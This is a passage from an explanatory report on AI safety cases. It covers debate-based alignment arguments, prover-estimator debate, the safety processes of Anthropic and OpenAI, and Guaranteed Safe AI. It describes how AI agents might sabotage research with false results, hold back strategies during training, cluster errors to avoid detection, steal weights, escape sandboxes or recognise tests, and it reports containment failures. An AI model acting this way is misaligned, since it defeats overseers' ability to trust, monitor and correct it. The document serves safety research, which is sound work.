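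In 717 missions with four agents, all four succeeded 53.3% of the time. From the results for single agents and pairs alone, the method guaranteed a rate of at least 24.6%. Adding the results for groups of three raised this lower bound to 41.2%. A direct count of the 717 complete runs supports a lower bound of about 50%, so the method is mainly useful when complete runs are unavailable.

An alternative, fitting a standard statistical model of dependence and calculating the joint success rate from it, can give the wrong answer even when the model matches every individual and pairwise rate. Bhardwaj and colleagues built a case in which such a model gave a joint success rate of 39% when the true rate was 33%. With 250 simulated missions, the resulting lower bound was correct in 72 of 200 trials. With 2,000 missions, it was correct in only two, because more data narrowed the interval around the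 wrong number. The worst-case bound was correct in every trial.

The number of patterns in the worst-case search doubles with each component, so the calculation is practical for small groups but not for a pipeline of fifty stages. Each resulting bound also applies only to the missions, model versions and arrangement that the team tested. If the team upgrades one of the models, the bound no longer supports a safety case that cites it.

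### Putting a number on a whole safety case

Some people want a similar number for how confident a decision-maker should be that the argument's top claim is true. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried to calculate one in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, using Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0 framework. They compare this confidence to trust in a weather forecaster. A forecast of sunshine tomorrow is a claim, and the forecaster's record of being right 19 times out of 20 with such forecasts indicates how far to trust it.

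They used part of a published template for arguing that a model can't enable serious cyberattacks. The claim is that the developer would detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline within seven days. It has three sub-claims, each with evidence and a side claim about that evidence, for example that a test of the shutdown procedure was realistic. A seventh element states that the three activities follow one another without delay. Barrett and colleagues assigned these values for illustration:

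| Sub-claim | Confidence given the evidence | Confidence in the side claim |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring detects every new kind of attack within 1 day | 60% | 80% |
| The developer updates the safety case within 5 days | 90% | 90% |
| The model goes offline within 1 day after that | 80% | 70% |
| The activities follow one another without delay | not applicable | 80% |

Assurance 2.0 offers two ways to combine such values, both of them rules for components that must all work. The "sum of doubts" method subtracts all the doubts from 1. Here the doubts add up to 150%, so the method gives no guarantee. Multiplying the seven values gives about 17%. Barrett and colleagues write that both methods assume the claims are independent, but the sum of doubts does not require independence.

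Reaching 95% confidence in this fragment would require about 99.3% confidence in each of its seven elements, because 5% total doubt split seven ways is about 0.7% each. A complete safety case has many more elements, so each would need even higher confidence. Barrett and colleagues think confidence that high would be very hard to justify for judgements about future events, such as whether executives would shut down a profitable model.

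The calculation can also penalise careful work. If an author states a premise that a colleague would have left implicit, the number falls even though the argument is clearer. Bloomfield and Rushby allow people to adjust the values by hand to compensate, but this adds another subjective judgement. The claims are also not independent in practice. The same team and budget might support monitoring, revision and shutdown, so one staffing problem could affect all three.

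Practitioners are also sceptical of numerical methods. Barrett and colleagues report that in the interviews for *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024), 13 of 19 practitioners viewed them negatively and one viewed them positively.

To make the starting values less subjective, Barrett and colleagues tried a panel of 50 instances of OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, with roles such as economist or policy analyst. The instances gave estimates, saw a summary of each other's answers and revised their own over up to five rounds. On 100 forecasting questions, the panel's probabilities were better calibrated than those from the forecasting site Metaculus. One doubt the panel assessed was that developers have incentives not to shut a model down. It put the probability of this at 67%, with a standard deviation of 6 points over ten repeated runs.

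This shows that the procedure gives similar answers each time. It is weak evidence that the answers are right, because the 50 experts were one model in different roles. Bhardwaj and colleagues' results suggest that the members of such a panel would make many of the same mistakes. Barrett and colleagues expect a mixture of human experts and models to work better.

Barrett and colleagues conclude, as Bloomfield and Rushby had, that the numbers are most useful for comparisons. In the example, resolving a doubt about monitoring would raise the calculated confidence from 17% to 25%, while resolving a doubt about the shutdown procedure would raise it only to 20%. A team could use this to decide what to investigate first, even if it trusts none of the three figures. For the final decision, they recommend showing executives the quality of the evidence and argument, and the degree of agreement among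 outside experts, alongside any overall number. They also want outside reviewers to search for flaws, and they call for common guidelines for assessing confidence, which they believe AI developers lack.

Another suggestion is to put the probability inside the claim. A developer could claim that the probability of harm above a stated size is at most some stated value, instead of claiming that a model poses no unacceptable risk and then estimating confidence in that statement. The argument then has to support that value explicitly, with test results and rules for combining them. This is harder for new kinds of attack because there is no past record for estimating their rate. Barrett and colleagues suggest that for these attacks, a safety case might have to argue that society could withstand and recover from them.

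## Claims about the trained model itself

Two lines were enough to specify the coding agent's gateway, because "names a file in the project folder" has an exact meaning. Nobody has agreed on a similarly exact specification for "the model answers honestly". If the programmer asks whether the tests passed, she can check the answer against the log, but if she asks whether a design will cause trouble in five years, there is no record to check. A wrong answer to that question could be a lie or an honest mistake. In its 2025 research agenda, UK AISI (the AI Security Institute) still listed a formal definition of honesty among the problems it wanted solved.

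### Proofs about neural networks

A trained network is a fixed program, so engineers can in principle prove things about it. Suppose a tiny network takes one number x between −1 and 1 and has two units, each of which outputs zero if its input is negative:

```
h1 = max(0, x)      h2 = max(0, −x)      y = h1 + h2
```

The property to prove is y ≤ 1. Each unit's output lies between 0 and 1, so adding the two ranges shows only that y ≤ 2. A verifier can prove y ≤ 1 by treating positive and negative x separately, since one unit then outputs 0 and the other at most 1. But each unit of this kind can double the number of cases, and 30 units can produce more than a billion. Tighter bounds let a verifier skip many cases, but the work still tends to grow quickly with network size, and frontier models are enormous.

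The properties are narrow too. A typical one is that no small change to a particular picture alters the label the network gives it. Engineers can define "small" with a number, which makes the property provable, but a proof of it doesn't cover other pictures or show that the label is right. A similar proof for a language model might show that its answer stays the same when someone misspells a word in the question, but it wouldn't show that the answer is honest, since a model that lies consistently would also have this property.

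Feakins and colleagues expect formal methods to struggle with general-purpose networks, because there have long been doubts about using these methods on much simpler software. The paper they cite for those doubts dates from 1993, and the correctness proof of the seL4 kernel has since resolved some of them. But seL4's developers could write down what a correct kernel does, and general-purpose networks have no comparable specification.

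*Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases* (Pfau, 2025) describes an approach between testing a model and verifying it completely. Researchers prove that a training method produces a safe model if training converges on a best strategy, then use experiments to argue that it did converge. UK AISI calls such proofs "asymptotic guarantees" because they assume enough data, training time and network capacity. The theorem is about the rules of training, so researchers don't have to prove anything about the network's individual weights.

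### A safety case based on debate

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed example. In debate, two AI systems argue over an answer, a human judge or a model that imitates one decides who won, and training rewards the winner. A person may be able to settle a narrow dispute without understanding the whole answer. For example, one system might write a large change to a program while the other looks for flaws. After several exchanges, they might disagree only about which version of a library the company uses, and the judge can look that up.

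The sketch concerns a hypothetical AI agent, slightly more capable than people, that does research inside an AI company. It might sabotage the research by reporting false results. The agent works in an offline data centre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends back something like a research paper. The developers then reset the data centre. Four claims lead to the conclusion that the agent won't cause an unacceptable outcome:

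| Claim | Statement | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Convergence | Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game, where neither debater could gain much by changing its policy | A description of the trained agent |
| Correctness | In any such equilibrium, the agent makes mistakes in at most a fraction ε′ of cases | Together with convergence, an error rate at the end of training |
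| Drift | During use, the error rate doesn't rise above a somewhat higher limit, ε | An error rate for the agent at work |
| Harm | An agent with an error rate of at most ε can't cause an unacceptable outcome | The conclusion |

The short names are added here for convenience. The four claims fit together like contracts, since each one supplies what the next assumes, and the combination is easy to check. Supporting the claims is much harder. Buhl and colleagues mark what each sub-claim would need, and they leave some of the evidence boxes in their diagram empty:

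| Support | What it has to establish |
|---|---|
| Mathematical proof | Debaters with realistic computing power can reach an equilibrium. The debate gives nearly the same answers as a much more expensive process that examines every argument |
| Experiments and observation | Training has stopped improving the debaters. Human judges make no large systematic errors, and the model that imitates them is accurate |
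| Threat modelling, design checks and calculation | Retraining keeps up with changes during use. Sabotage takes many bad actions, and the agent can't take that many |
| Weak or indirect support | Ordinary training can find the equilibrium in a reasonable time |
| No support yet | The main danger in training is that the agent avoids exploring, and this agent has not done so. Small changes in probabilities don't alter the answers |

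The claim about finding the equilibrium has weak support because the theorem behind it covers only "tabular" games, whose strategies fit in a table, and debate between language models isn't such a game.

Exploration is a larger gap. Training can reward only the strategies that a model tries. A model could hide a good counterargument from people by not using it during training, so training would never reinforce it. The debaters would then appear to have converged without having reached the global equilibrium. One suggested test is to freeze one debater and train its opponent further. If the frozen debater's reward hardly falls, that is evidence that the frozen debater hadn't been avoiding better strategies during training. Buhl and colleagues say they don't yet know how to get a robust guarantee, and they call this a major gap.

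People can't check most of the agent's answers against the truth, so the correctness claim relies on an imaginary process, M, that expands every argument and counterargument and asks a judge about every branch. M serves as a specification. A proof would show that debate, the training game, gives nearly the same answers as M, but people would have to judge from other evidence whether M's answers are mostly true.

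There are two reasons to doubt that it does. Experienced researchers may know from many past cases that a project will fail, yet be unable to argue it step by step. A debater could also use a term in one sense in one branch and in another sense elsewhere, the same mistake as in Graydon's Desert Bank example, and judges who see only the ends of branches would miss the switch.

### The debate theorems

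Buhl and colleagues cite a theorem from earlier work by Irving, Barnes, Christiano and others:

```
If    both debaters have unlimited computing power,
      both play optimally,
      the judge runs in polynomial time,
and   the rules allow cross-examination,
then  debate gives the right answer to every question in NEXP.
```

Polynomial time means the judge's work grows at most as a fixed power of the question's length. NEXP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which a "yes" has a proof that a computer can check in exponential time. Such a proof may be far too long for anyone to read. The debater arguing "yes" claims to have one, and the opponent names a single place where it goes wrong. If the proof has a suitable form, the judge only needs to ask about the few entries around that place. Cross-examination penalizes inconsistent answers, so the debater arguing "yes" can't invent a new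 proof for each of the judge's questions.

Real debaters have limited computing power, so a dishonest one can use an obfuscated argument, which divides an easy question into many hard subclaims, one of which is false. Both debaters may know that there is a flaw, but neither can find it in a reasonable time. The honest debater then can't win, although under the theorem one with unlimited computing power would. The problem appeared in experiments with people as well as in theory.

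An earlier protocol avoided obfuscation by making debaters write out the whole argument in a form that people can judge. That gives up the main advantage of debate, that the judge examines only one branch. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) keeps the single branch and changes the debaters' tasks. The prover, Alice, divides the question into subclaims, and the estimator, Bob, gives each one a probability. Alice then has to pick a probability that is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

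In a simplified example, Alice's argument needs all of 1,000 subclaims to be true, but one is false and neither debater can tell which. Under the old rules, Bob has to find it, and he will almost always fail. Under the new rules, he can give every subclaim a probability of 99.9%. Neither debater has better estimates, so Alice can't pick one to attack. The 1,000 doubts of 0.1% add up to 100%, which leaves her conclusion without support.

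Some honest arguments fail in the same way. If all 1,000 subclaims are true, Bob can still answer 99.9% each time, and each estimate is wrong by so little that Alice gains almost nothing from a challenge. Her argument is unstable because tiny changes in the subclaims' probabilities can overturn the conclusion. It would be stable if any 900 of the subclaims were enough to establish the conclusion. Bob's estimates imply one false subclaim on average, so the probability that more than 100 are false is at most 1 in 101, however the subclaims depend on each other.

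In outline, the result for prover-estimator debate is:

```
Questions:     Yes-or-no questions whose right answer, whether yes
               or no, has a proof of length at most T. A machine that
               can consult human judgement checks it in time T.
Completeness:  If an honest Alice has a stable way of dividing the
               question into subclaims that she can solve, she can
               win against any dishonest Bob.
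Soundness:     An honest Bob can win on average against a dishonest
               Alice, with computing effort comparable to hers, even
               if her argument is unstable or obfuscated.
```

The analysis treats Alice as the leader, who commits to a strategy, and Bob as the follower, who replies to it. Soundness depends on this order because the proof constructs Bob by playing a fixed Alice repeatedly against herself. Only the completeness half of the analysis uses stability. When no stable argument exists, the protocol rejects Alice's argument even if it is right, which makes the agent less useful but not dishonest.

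The guarantee also covers almost all questions drawn from a given distribution, not every question. If the company's questions differ from those in training, the theorem no longer applies directly, so the safety case needs its drift claim.

The first version of the main theorem was wrong. Its definition of stability used conditional probabilities, which describe how likely a subclaim is given others. The July 2026 version uses the probability of each subclaim on its own. The last three authors, from UC Berkeley and the University of Texas at Austin, found and fixed the error. A proof assistant would have rejected an invalid proof, but people would still have had to find a definition that both makes the theorem true and suits real arguments.

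Nobody has established that the arguments an AI research agent needs are stable. Experimental evidence about debate is also limited. Buhl and colleagues report that debate has made judges more accurate when the debaters had information the judges lacked, such as a text only the debaters could read. This benefit hasn't carried over to cases where the difference in information is small or absent, and a capable research agent would often differ from its judges in skill rather than information.

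### From an error rate to harm

Retraining during use supports the drift claim. The developers debate every answer and action, and regularly update the agent with the same rewards as before. Let ρ be the most that one bad decision can cost, k the delay before retraining, and T the total number of decisions. Compared with a fully aligned agent, the total loss is then at most some constant times:

```
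ρ k √T  +  ρ ε′ T
```

The first term covers the losses before retraining corrects a problem, and when divided by T, it shrinks as the number of decisions grows. The second term covers the mistakes that debate never removes, and it stays at ρε′ per decision. The bound is useful only when single decisions can't do much damage. If one decision could cause a catastrophe, ρ is enormous, and Buhl and colleagues agree that the drift claim and the harm claim then no longer hold.

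The proposal for the harm claim is to estimate how many bad actions a successful sabotage needs, then calculate whether the agent could take that many in one session. Suppose the agent takes 2,000 actions per session with an error rate of 0.1%, so it averages two bad actions per session, and sabotage needs 20. If errors were independent, 20 in one session would be far rarer than one in a billion. But an agent that chose when to err could behave perfectly in nine sessions and take 20 bad actions in the tenth. It would still average two per session, but it would sabotage a tenth of the papers.

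UK AISI recognises this problem. Learning theory usually treats the remaining errors as random, but in the worst case for safety, the model controls them. Buhl and colleagues assume that each error causes the maximum possible damage, and they add further debates about the finished paper. A safety case that used their calculation would also have to bound how errors cluster, because the expected number of errors alone does not rule out the result above.

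The harm claim also assumes that the agent can't escape from the data centre. The sketch lists escape and malicious code as threats but develops only the argument about research sabotage. The other two threats depend largely on the software around the model, where proofs are more practical.

### Dividing the gaps among specialists

UK AISI uses such sketches to plan research. Its alignment team writes the safety case that a proposed safety method would need and looks for claims that lack support. It then tries to restate each gap as a problem in an established field, so that specialists who have never worked on AI safety can attempt it.

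One example is hidden bad behaviour, where a model may act well on every input that testers try but badly on some input nearby. The institute calls the search for such inputs "eliciting bad contexts". Interpretability researchers, who study a network's internal workings, can try to find these inputs without explaining the whole network. Meanwhile, researchers who design debate protocols can assume that someone will solve this problem.

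Researchers in other fields could work on other gaps. Complexity theorists could look for ways to turn unstable computations into stable ones, as threshold theorems do in other settings. Cognitive scientists could study which questions human judges systematically get wrong. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* sorts the questions by discipline, roughly from the most theoretical to the most empirical, for people seeking grants from its Alignment Project.

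Prover-estimator debate is the clearest result so far. The sketch left a place for a proof that debate can avoid obfuscated arguments, and a paper supplied one soon afterwards. Theorists at two universities later repaired the proof, the kind of outside contribution the institute hopes for. The institute believes that most of its questions can be worked on independently, and that they could occupy ten times as many theorists as now work on alignment.

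The repair also shows a risk in working separately. The institute wants experiments on whether stability is a problem in practice. A team that had tested arguments for the first definition of stability would have measured a property that the corrected theorem doesn't use. That team and the one proving the theorem could both have done sound work and still left a gap in the safety case. Rushby feared such gaps could arise when the people who define a sub-claim understand it differently from the people who use it.

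### Safety cases at Anthropic and OpenAI

Buhl and colleagues wrote about a hypothetical agent, but Anthropic's report covered a real model, Claude Opus 4. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) explains how working with a real system changed the argument. Anthropic called its report a "sabotage risk report" because in other industries "safety case" implies more rigour than AI developers can yet offer.

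Anthropic had planned three large, mostly independent arguments: that the model can't carry out catastrophic sabotage, that it doesn't intend to try, and that the company would notice and stop an attempt. None was strong enough alone. Without monitoring, current models can already do considerable harm. Bowman was fairly convinced that the model had no hidden malign aims, but he couldn't rule out that a rare situation might push it out of its normal behaviour. And no developer had all the infrastructure needed to argue convincingly that it would notice and stop an attempt.

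The team listed nine representative pathways to catastrophe, such as the model tampering with safety experiments or stealing its own weights. It then defended a few dozen small claims, such as that a particular monitor would react in a particular situation. For each pathway, the team took a couple of pages to explain how these claims together show that the risk is low.

Small claims make the effects of a weakness easier to trace. The team found that a file permissions problem nobody had been tracking affected two or three of the nine pathways. This detail might never have come up in a single argument about whether the company could stop sabotage. The argument still depends on the premise that the list of pathways is complete. Anthropic has not proved this, but it revised the list until it was reasonably confident that ruling out these nine would rule out sabotage more broadly.

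The 60-page report took about six months, and most of the recent work went into finding out who would see strange behaviour, whom they would tell and how quickly anyone would respond. An internal team and METR, an independent nonprofit, reviewed the report and accepted its conclusion, though both disagreed with some details. Anthropic has promised similar reports for all future models that advance the frontier.

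OpenAI's published guidelines begin earlier, with training. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding what it does.) The company called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", since new and complex behaviour at each level of ability makes them hard to write as rigorously as in aviation. According to The Indian Express, the guidelines divide the work into three parts and don't cover later use of the model:

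| Part | Examples |
|---|---|
| Alignment training | Check training tasks so that they don't reward cheating, penalise attempts to exploit the test environment, and track whether the model recognises tests |
| Containment | Strengthen the sandboxes and the systems around them, and have models from the training run search for gaps |
| Monitoring | Watch for misaligned actions as they happen, alert someone on call, and pause the run automatically |

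Unlike Anthropic's original plan, this division has no argument that the model is incapable of harm, which fits Bowman's experience. The parts also depend on each other. Some monitors read the model's written reasoning, and they work only if that reasoning shows what the model is doing. In contract terms, monitoring assumes this and alignment training has to guarantee it. OpenAI advises against letting automated graders see the reasoning during training, because a model could learn to write reasoning that they score highly.

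By November, safety cases had become one of OpenAI's "new processes", according to *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). This is compatible with the September caveat, since a company can write safety cases routinely long before they match those in aviation. The update widens the scope to research, internal use and public release, with a safety review before each move to the next stage. It also arranges the protections in four layers. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on sandboxing and monitoring because it can't yet fully rely on alignment. Alignment and system-level controls matter more once people use the model for practical work. OpenAI argues that if one layer fails, the others still help, but how much they help depends on how often the layers fail together.

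Containment has already failed at OpenAI. Its agents' attack on the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026 convinced the company that it shouldn't depend on sandboxing alone. On 20 September a configuration flaw gave a model in training limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the November update. The company has since built a control that can halt further output from research workloads within 35 seconds of a stop command, without relying on each workload's own shutdown mechanism. Engineers can test that claim without knowing what the model has learned, because it is about software.

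None of these accounts mentions a machine-checked proof about a frontier model. Bowman describes findings about alignment, monitoring and security, and OpenAI describes reviews, monitoring and attempts to break its own containment. A talk and a set of blog posts can't list everything in the underlying documents, but such a proof would be so remarkable that a developer would probably announce it. The debate sketch calls for proofs, but only about an idealised game.

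### Objections from safety engineers

Feakins and colleagues accept that AI developers can learn from safety cases, but think most work on alignment uses the name without enough of the method. Developers justify safety cases by their record in industries such as aviation, but that record doesn't support safety cases that leave out the techniques those industries used.

Their main complaint is that many AI proposals make the case for safety only after the model is finished, on the basis that tests found no dangerous behaviour. They argue that an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions made throughout its design, not because test aircraft did not crash. They also criticise how the proposals treat hazards. One influential proposal counts only outcomes with thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage, which leaves unclear when a badly specified goal becomes a hazard and who decides.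 In another, a claim that the system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack rests directly on evidence, without an argument for why the evidence is enough. None of the alignment safety cases they cite had been through formal peer review.

Their alternative starts with a risk assessment. Developers identify hazards, remove those they can and reduce the others, and a named person decides whether to accept the remaining risk. In simplified outline, their example is:

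```
Goal: The frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact.
|
`-- Strategy: Argument over identified hazardous events
    |
    |-- Goal: Deceptive alignment is under control.
    |   `-- Controls in development, deployment and afterwards
    |
    `-- Goal: CBRN capabilities are under control.
        `-- Controls in development, deployment and afterwards
```

Deceptive alignment means that a model behaves well in training while pursuing other aims. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The reasoning about the CBRN hazard is that developers can't remove every dangerous fact from the training data, so they train the model with human feedback to refuse harmful requests. This works imperfectly, so they also train it to reason about safety rules before it answers. The risk owner may then accept a side effect of human feedback, such as a greater tendency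 to flatter users.

This makes decisions during development visible, but doesn't strengthen the evidence. The example draws on published research about different systems and includes only two of many possible hazards, as Feakins and colleagues say. They also mention that OpenAI and Apollo Research reduced scheming from over 10% to under 1%, and suggest that a developer might accept the rest as residual risk. A rate just below 1% could still mean thousands of incidents in a million tasks. A deceptive model might also have recognised the tests. The debate sketch at least addresses that possibility by including the question of what would show that a model isn't holding back.

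Defenders can also reply that a sketch isn't a finished safety case. Buhl and colleagues write that nobody can make a strong argument from their sketch with current techniques, and they use it to find out what is missing. The complaint about timing also fits their work poorly, since the argument is mostly about training and continues through use, and Feakins and colleagues don't cite the debate sketch when making that complaint. In response to the complaint about evidence without argument, defenders can point out that the sketch's notation includes a step for explaining why evidence supports a claim, although authors still have to write the explanation.

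The events of 2026 nevertheless favour Feakins and colleagues on timing. In July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reported that limited internal use of a long-running model had revealed failures that its pre-deployment evaluations missed. The incident of 20 September happened during training, so a safety case that applied only to release would have come too late to prevent it. Anthropic's experience also supports their objection to a suggestion that arguments about a developer's culture and procedures matter only for less capable systems. Bowman's team spent months asking hundreds of people how they would respond to a model that misbehaved.

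## From the formal claim to the real world

A machine-checked proof leaves two gaps that no proof checker can close. The specification may not capture what people want, and the formal model of the environment may not match the real environment. The size of these gaps depends on the harm the safety case addresses.

### Two kinds of harm

Engineers can define some harms at a software boundary, such as data sent to an unapproved address. They can't easily do this for advice that leads to an injury. Specifications for the two might read:

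```
Data:    For every message m that leaves the system,
         the address of m belongs to A.

Advice:  For every reader r and every answer a,
         P(r is injured, given a)
             ≤ P(r is injured, given no answer) + δ.
```

Here A is the set of approved addresses and δ is a small permitted increase in risk. The comparison with giving no answer follows Ammann's suggestion in *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 plan of a British research programme. A gateway can check the data rule by inspecting the message, but checking the advice rule would require information about who will read the answer, whether they will follow it and how healthy they are.

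Even the data rule has both gaps. The programmer may want to keep her customers' records private, but if an approved address belongs to a website where anyone can read the uploads, the specification still allows the records to be sent there. An address is also only a name, which other systems translate into a particular machine. If the company that owns the name gives it up and a stranger buys it, the gateway will send data to the stranger without breaking the rule. In the travel contract, the coverage and fidelity conditions dealt with this second gap.

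Both gaps are much wider for advice. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, consider a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful can depend on many facts about the world, and people disagree about borderline cases. Forbidding only advice that the chatbot "believes" to be harmful would require a reliable way to find out what a neural network believes.

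Engineers could use a measurable substitute, such as whether every answer about exercise includes a medical warning. But substitutes tend to fail once a system optimises for them, a problem known as Goodhart's law. A chatbot could attach the same warning to every answer until readers stopped noticing it.

### A model of the world as well as the software

Guaranteed Safe AI, as Dalrymple and colleagues call their proposal, is the most ambitious attempt to deal with both gaps. It has three parts:

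- The world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world.
- The safety specification states which of these effects are acceptable.
- The verifier produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification, provided that the world model is right. The guarantee may be a proof, an upper limit on the probability of failure, or an estimate that approaches such a limit as the computation continues.

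The AI system can remain opaque, because the verifier can check each output before it takes effect. Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways of building each part by how much safety they would provide if they worked:

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, only assumptions implicit in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | Judgements by a pool of people | Improvised tests |
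| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, tested against models that people made | Ordinary language, which an opaque AI system interprets | A standard set of tests |
| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Handwritten formal rules for limited properties | Tests that vary a template at random |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they soundly simplify the laws of physics | Formal logic, with neural networks recognising some human concepts | Automated tests that adapt to the system's responses |
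| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | Rules that AI assembles from parts that people have audited | Adaptive tests that also use the system's internal states |
| 6 | | Handwritten formal rules for comprehensive properties | A search that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | | Everything that people might want, in every context | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
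| 8 | | | Level 7, with a known limit on what a finite search has missed |
| 9 | | | A sound upper limit on the probability of failure, which a proof can reduce to zero |
| 10 | | | Level 9, with a proof short enough for people to read |

The numbers are comparable only within a column. Dalrymple and colleagues think a strong guarantee requires a verifier at level 8 or higher. The specification for the coding agent's gateway is at level 3, and its proof is at level 9. The proof covers every request whatever the outside world is like, so it corresponds to level 5 for the world model. The advice rule can't reach that level because any answer could lead to an injury in some possible world, so it needs a model of people's health and behaviour.

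One of the paper's examples is a medical agent that diagnoses diseases and recommends treatment. Its specification requires precise diagnoses and effective recommendations, and its world model covers the human body and the environmental factors that affect disease. The example only names these components, and building them would be most of the work.

The paper suggests that specifications can be easier to write for a whole system than for its components. Engineers can define a collision, for example, but nobody can fully define what it means for a car's cameras to recognise every object correctly. The coding agent's case likewise restricts what leaves the system instead of defining good behaviour for the model.

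World models can also include their own uncertainty. Suppose that at each step the world model is wrong with probability at most ε, whatever has happened before. A plan that the verifier has proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. If ε is 0.1%, this lower bound is about 99% for 10 steps but 37% for 1,000. Guarantees over many steps therefore need extremely accurate models, and someone has to justify the value of ε with evidence from outside the proof.

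### ARIA's programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work on this approach since mid-2024. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme has a budget of £59 million. Its first director, Dalrymple, wanted to show that AI could work under mathematical guarantees in areas such as energy networks and clinical trials. He hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper", which checks its outputs against a specification.

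In spring 2025, ARIA (2025) planned to divide £1 million among up to five teams and then award £18 million to one organisation to develop specialised machine learning for the gatekeeper. ARIA cancelled the £18 million award that November. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general-purpose models had improved faster than he expected and would probably soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. The money went to a toolkit for mathematical modelling and proof.

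ARIA later dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and made cybersecurity its main application. Ammann, who has since succeeded Dalrymple as director, explains the programme's new direction partly on technical grounds and partly by her view that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

The results are preliminary. ARIA has funded mathematical research on world models and on certificates for systems that behave randomly. A team working on pharmaceutical supply chains has interviewed more than 80 professionals, built mathematical models of their processes and identified promising uses. The toolkit is still under development, and the programme is due to end in late 2027.

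ARIA plans to fund three to six teams through *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a £20 million call for cybersecurity proposals. In each eight-week cycle, a team spends six weeks building and verifying a component, an independent team attacks it for a week, and the builders spend the last week reviewing the results. The first projects were due to start in September 2026, but by early December ARIA had not announced who would run them.

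The two gaps are the reason for using independent attackers. ARIA warns that a specification may be incomplete, that the list of expected attacks may omit some, and that assumptions in the trusted base may fail once a system is in use. Its proofs also cover only attacks that make code misbehave by sending it data, which excludes misconfiguration, deception of staff, tampering by suppliers and physical side channels. ARIA estimates that the attacks its proofs cover account for 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks.

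The programme has therefore moved towards harms that engineers can define at a software boundary. ARIA attributes the change to the speed of AI progress, not to any discovery that guarantees about physical systems are impossible. But because the second round was cancelled, the programme is less likely to produce a demonstration in a physical setting, which would best answer its critics.

### Dickson's objections

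Andrew Dickson argues that strong guarantees about the physical world are out of reach, at least in the near term. Ammann, in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, replies to him and to other critics. Four of his objections concern the match between the model and the world:

- Models are incomplete. Engineers formally verified the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but they did not prove that the landing would succeed or that no transistor would fail.
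- Data about the starting state is poor. An exact prediction needs exact measurements, and nobody can measure a whole human body in enough detail.
- Many threats are too complex to model. Predicting whether a new virus will harm someone seems to require simulating the virus and the body together.
- Conditions change, so any guarantee will at best cover a short period.

Dickson concludes that we should not expect proofs that a drone will never hurt anyone or that a chatbot will never misinform.

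Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated part of this. They point out that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. They also argue that if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to be dangerous, then accurate enough models of the world must be possible. But such a model might exist only inside the AI system, in a form that people can't read or check, which would make it useless in a safety case.

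### How far the replies go

Ammann's main reply is that a model can be sound without being exact. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees is sound if the temperature does stay below 50, even if the model doesn't predict the exact temperature. Such conservative models allow a range of possibilities wide enough to include what really happens.

This works well for the data rule. Engineers can let the model deliver a message to any machine, rather than assume that an approved name leads to the right one. The gateway then has to encrypt each message so that only the intended organisation can read it. The safety case now depends on the organisation keeping its key secret, but no longer on who owns the name. The same approach works poorly for advice. A model that allowed every reaction by every reader would include injuries after any answer, so only a chatbot that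 never answered would pass.

Ammann's biological example falls between these extremes. To show that a virus can't infect people, she suggests checking whether any of its proteins could help it enter a human cell, rather than simulating the body. She acknowledges that this is beyond current abilities and that the test would reject some useful gene therapies. The test would also miss harms that don't require infection, such as poisoning, so someone would have to decide whether "can't infect" is the right specification.

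A second reply is to limit the domain. Ammann considers the approach suitable for electrical grids and supply chains, where the science is well understood, but not for chatbots. There is good evidence that narrow claims about software can hold when the software is attacked. In a programme by DARPA, the US defence research agency, formally verified components in real vehicles, including a helicopter with people aboard, withstood determined attackers.

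Steve Omohundro, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, takes the same approach to machines that make DNA. A biosafety board would approve a list of sequences, and the machine would refuse everything else. Engineers could then prove a claim about the list instead of about biology, just as the coding agent's gateway relies on approved addresses. The board would still have to judge which sequences are safe. A chatbot could likewise be limited to answers that doctors had approved, but it would no longer be a general adviser.

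Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop where the paper was drafted, objects that advocates cite narrow domains to argue that the approach is feasible, but cite the dangers of general AI to argue that it is important. This is a fair criticism of the advice case, where the narrow version doesn't do what people want from a chatbot. It applies less to infrastructure, because a verified component can protect a power grid from a general AI system without modelling that system.

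Ammann also proposes checking assumptions while the system runs. A monitor compares observations with the model's predictions and switches control to a simpler backup if they don't match. The main controller then needs only a proof that the system will stay in a state from which the backup can recover, and this proof may need to cover only two steps ahead.

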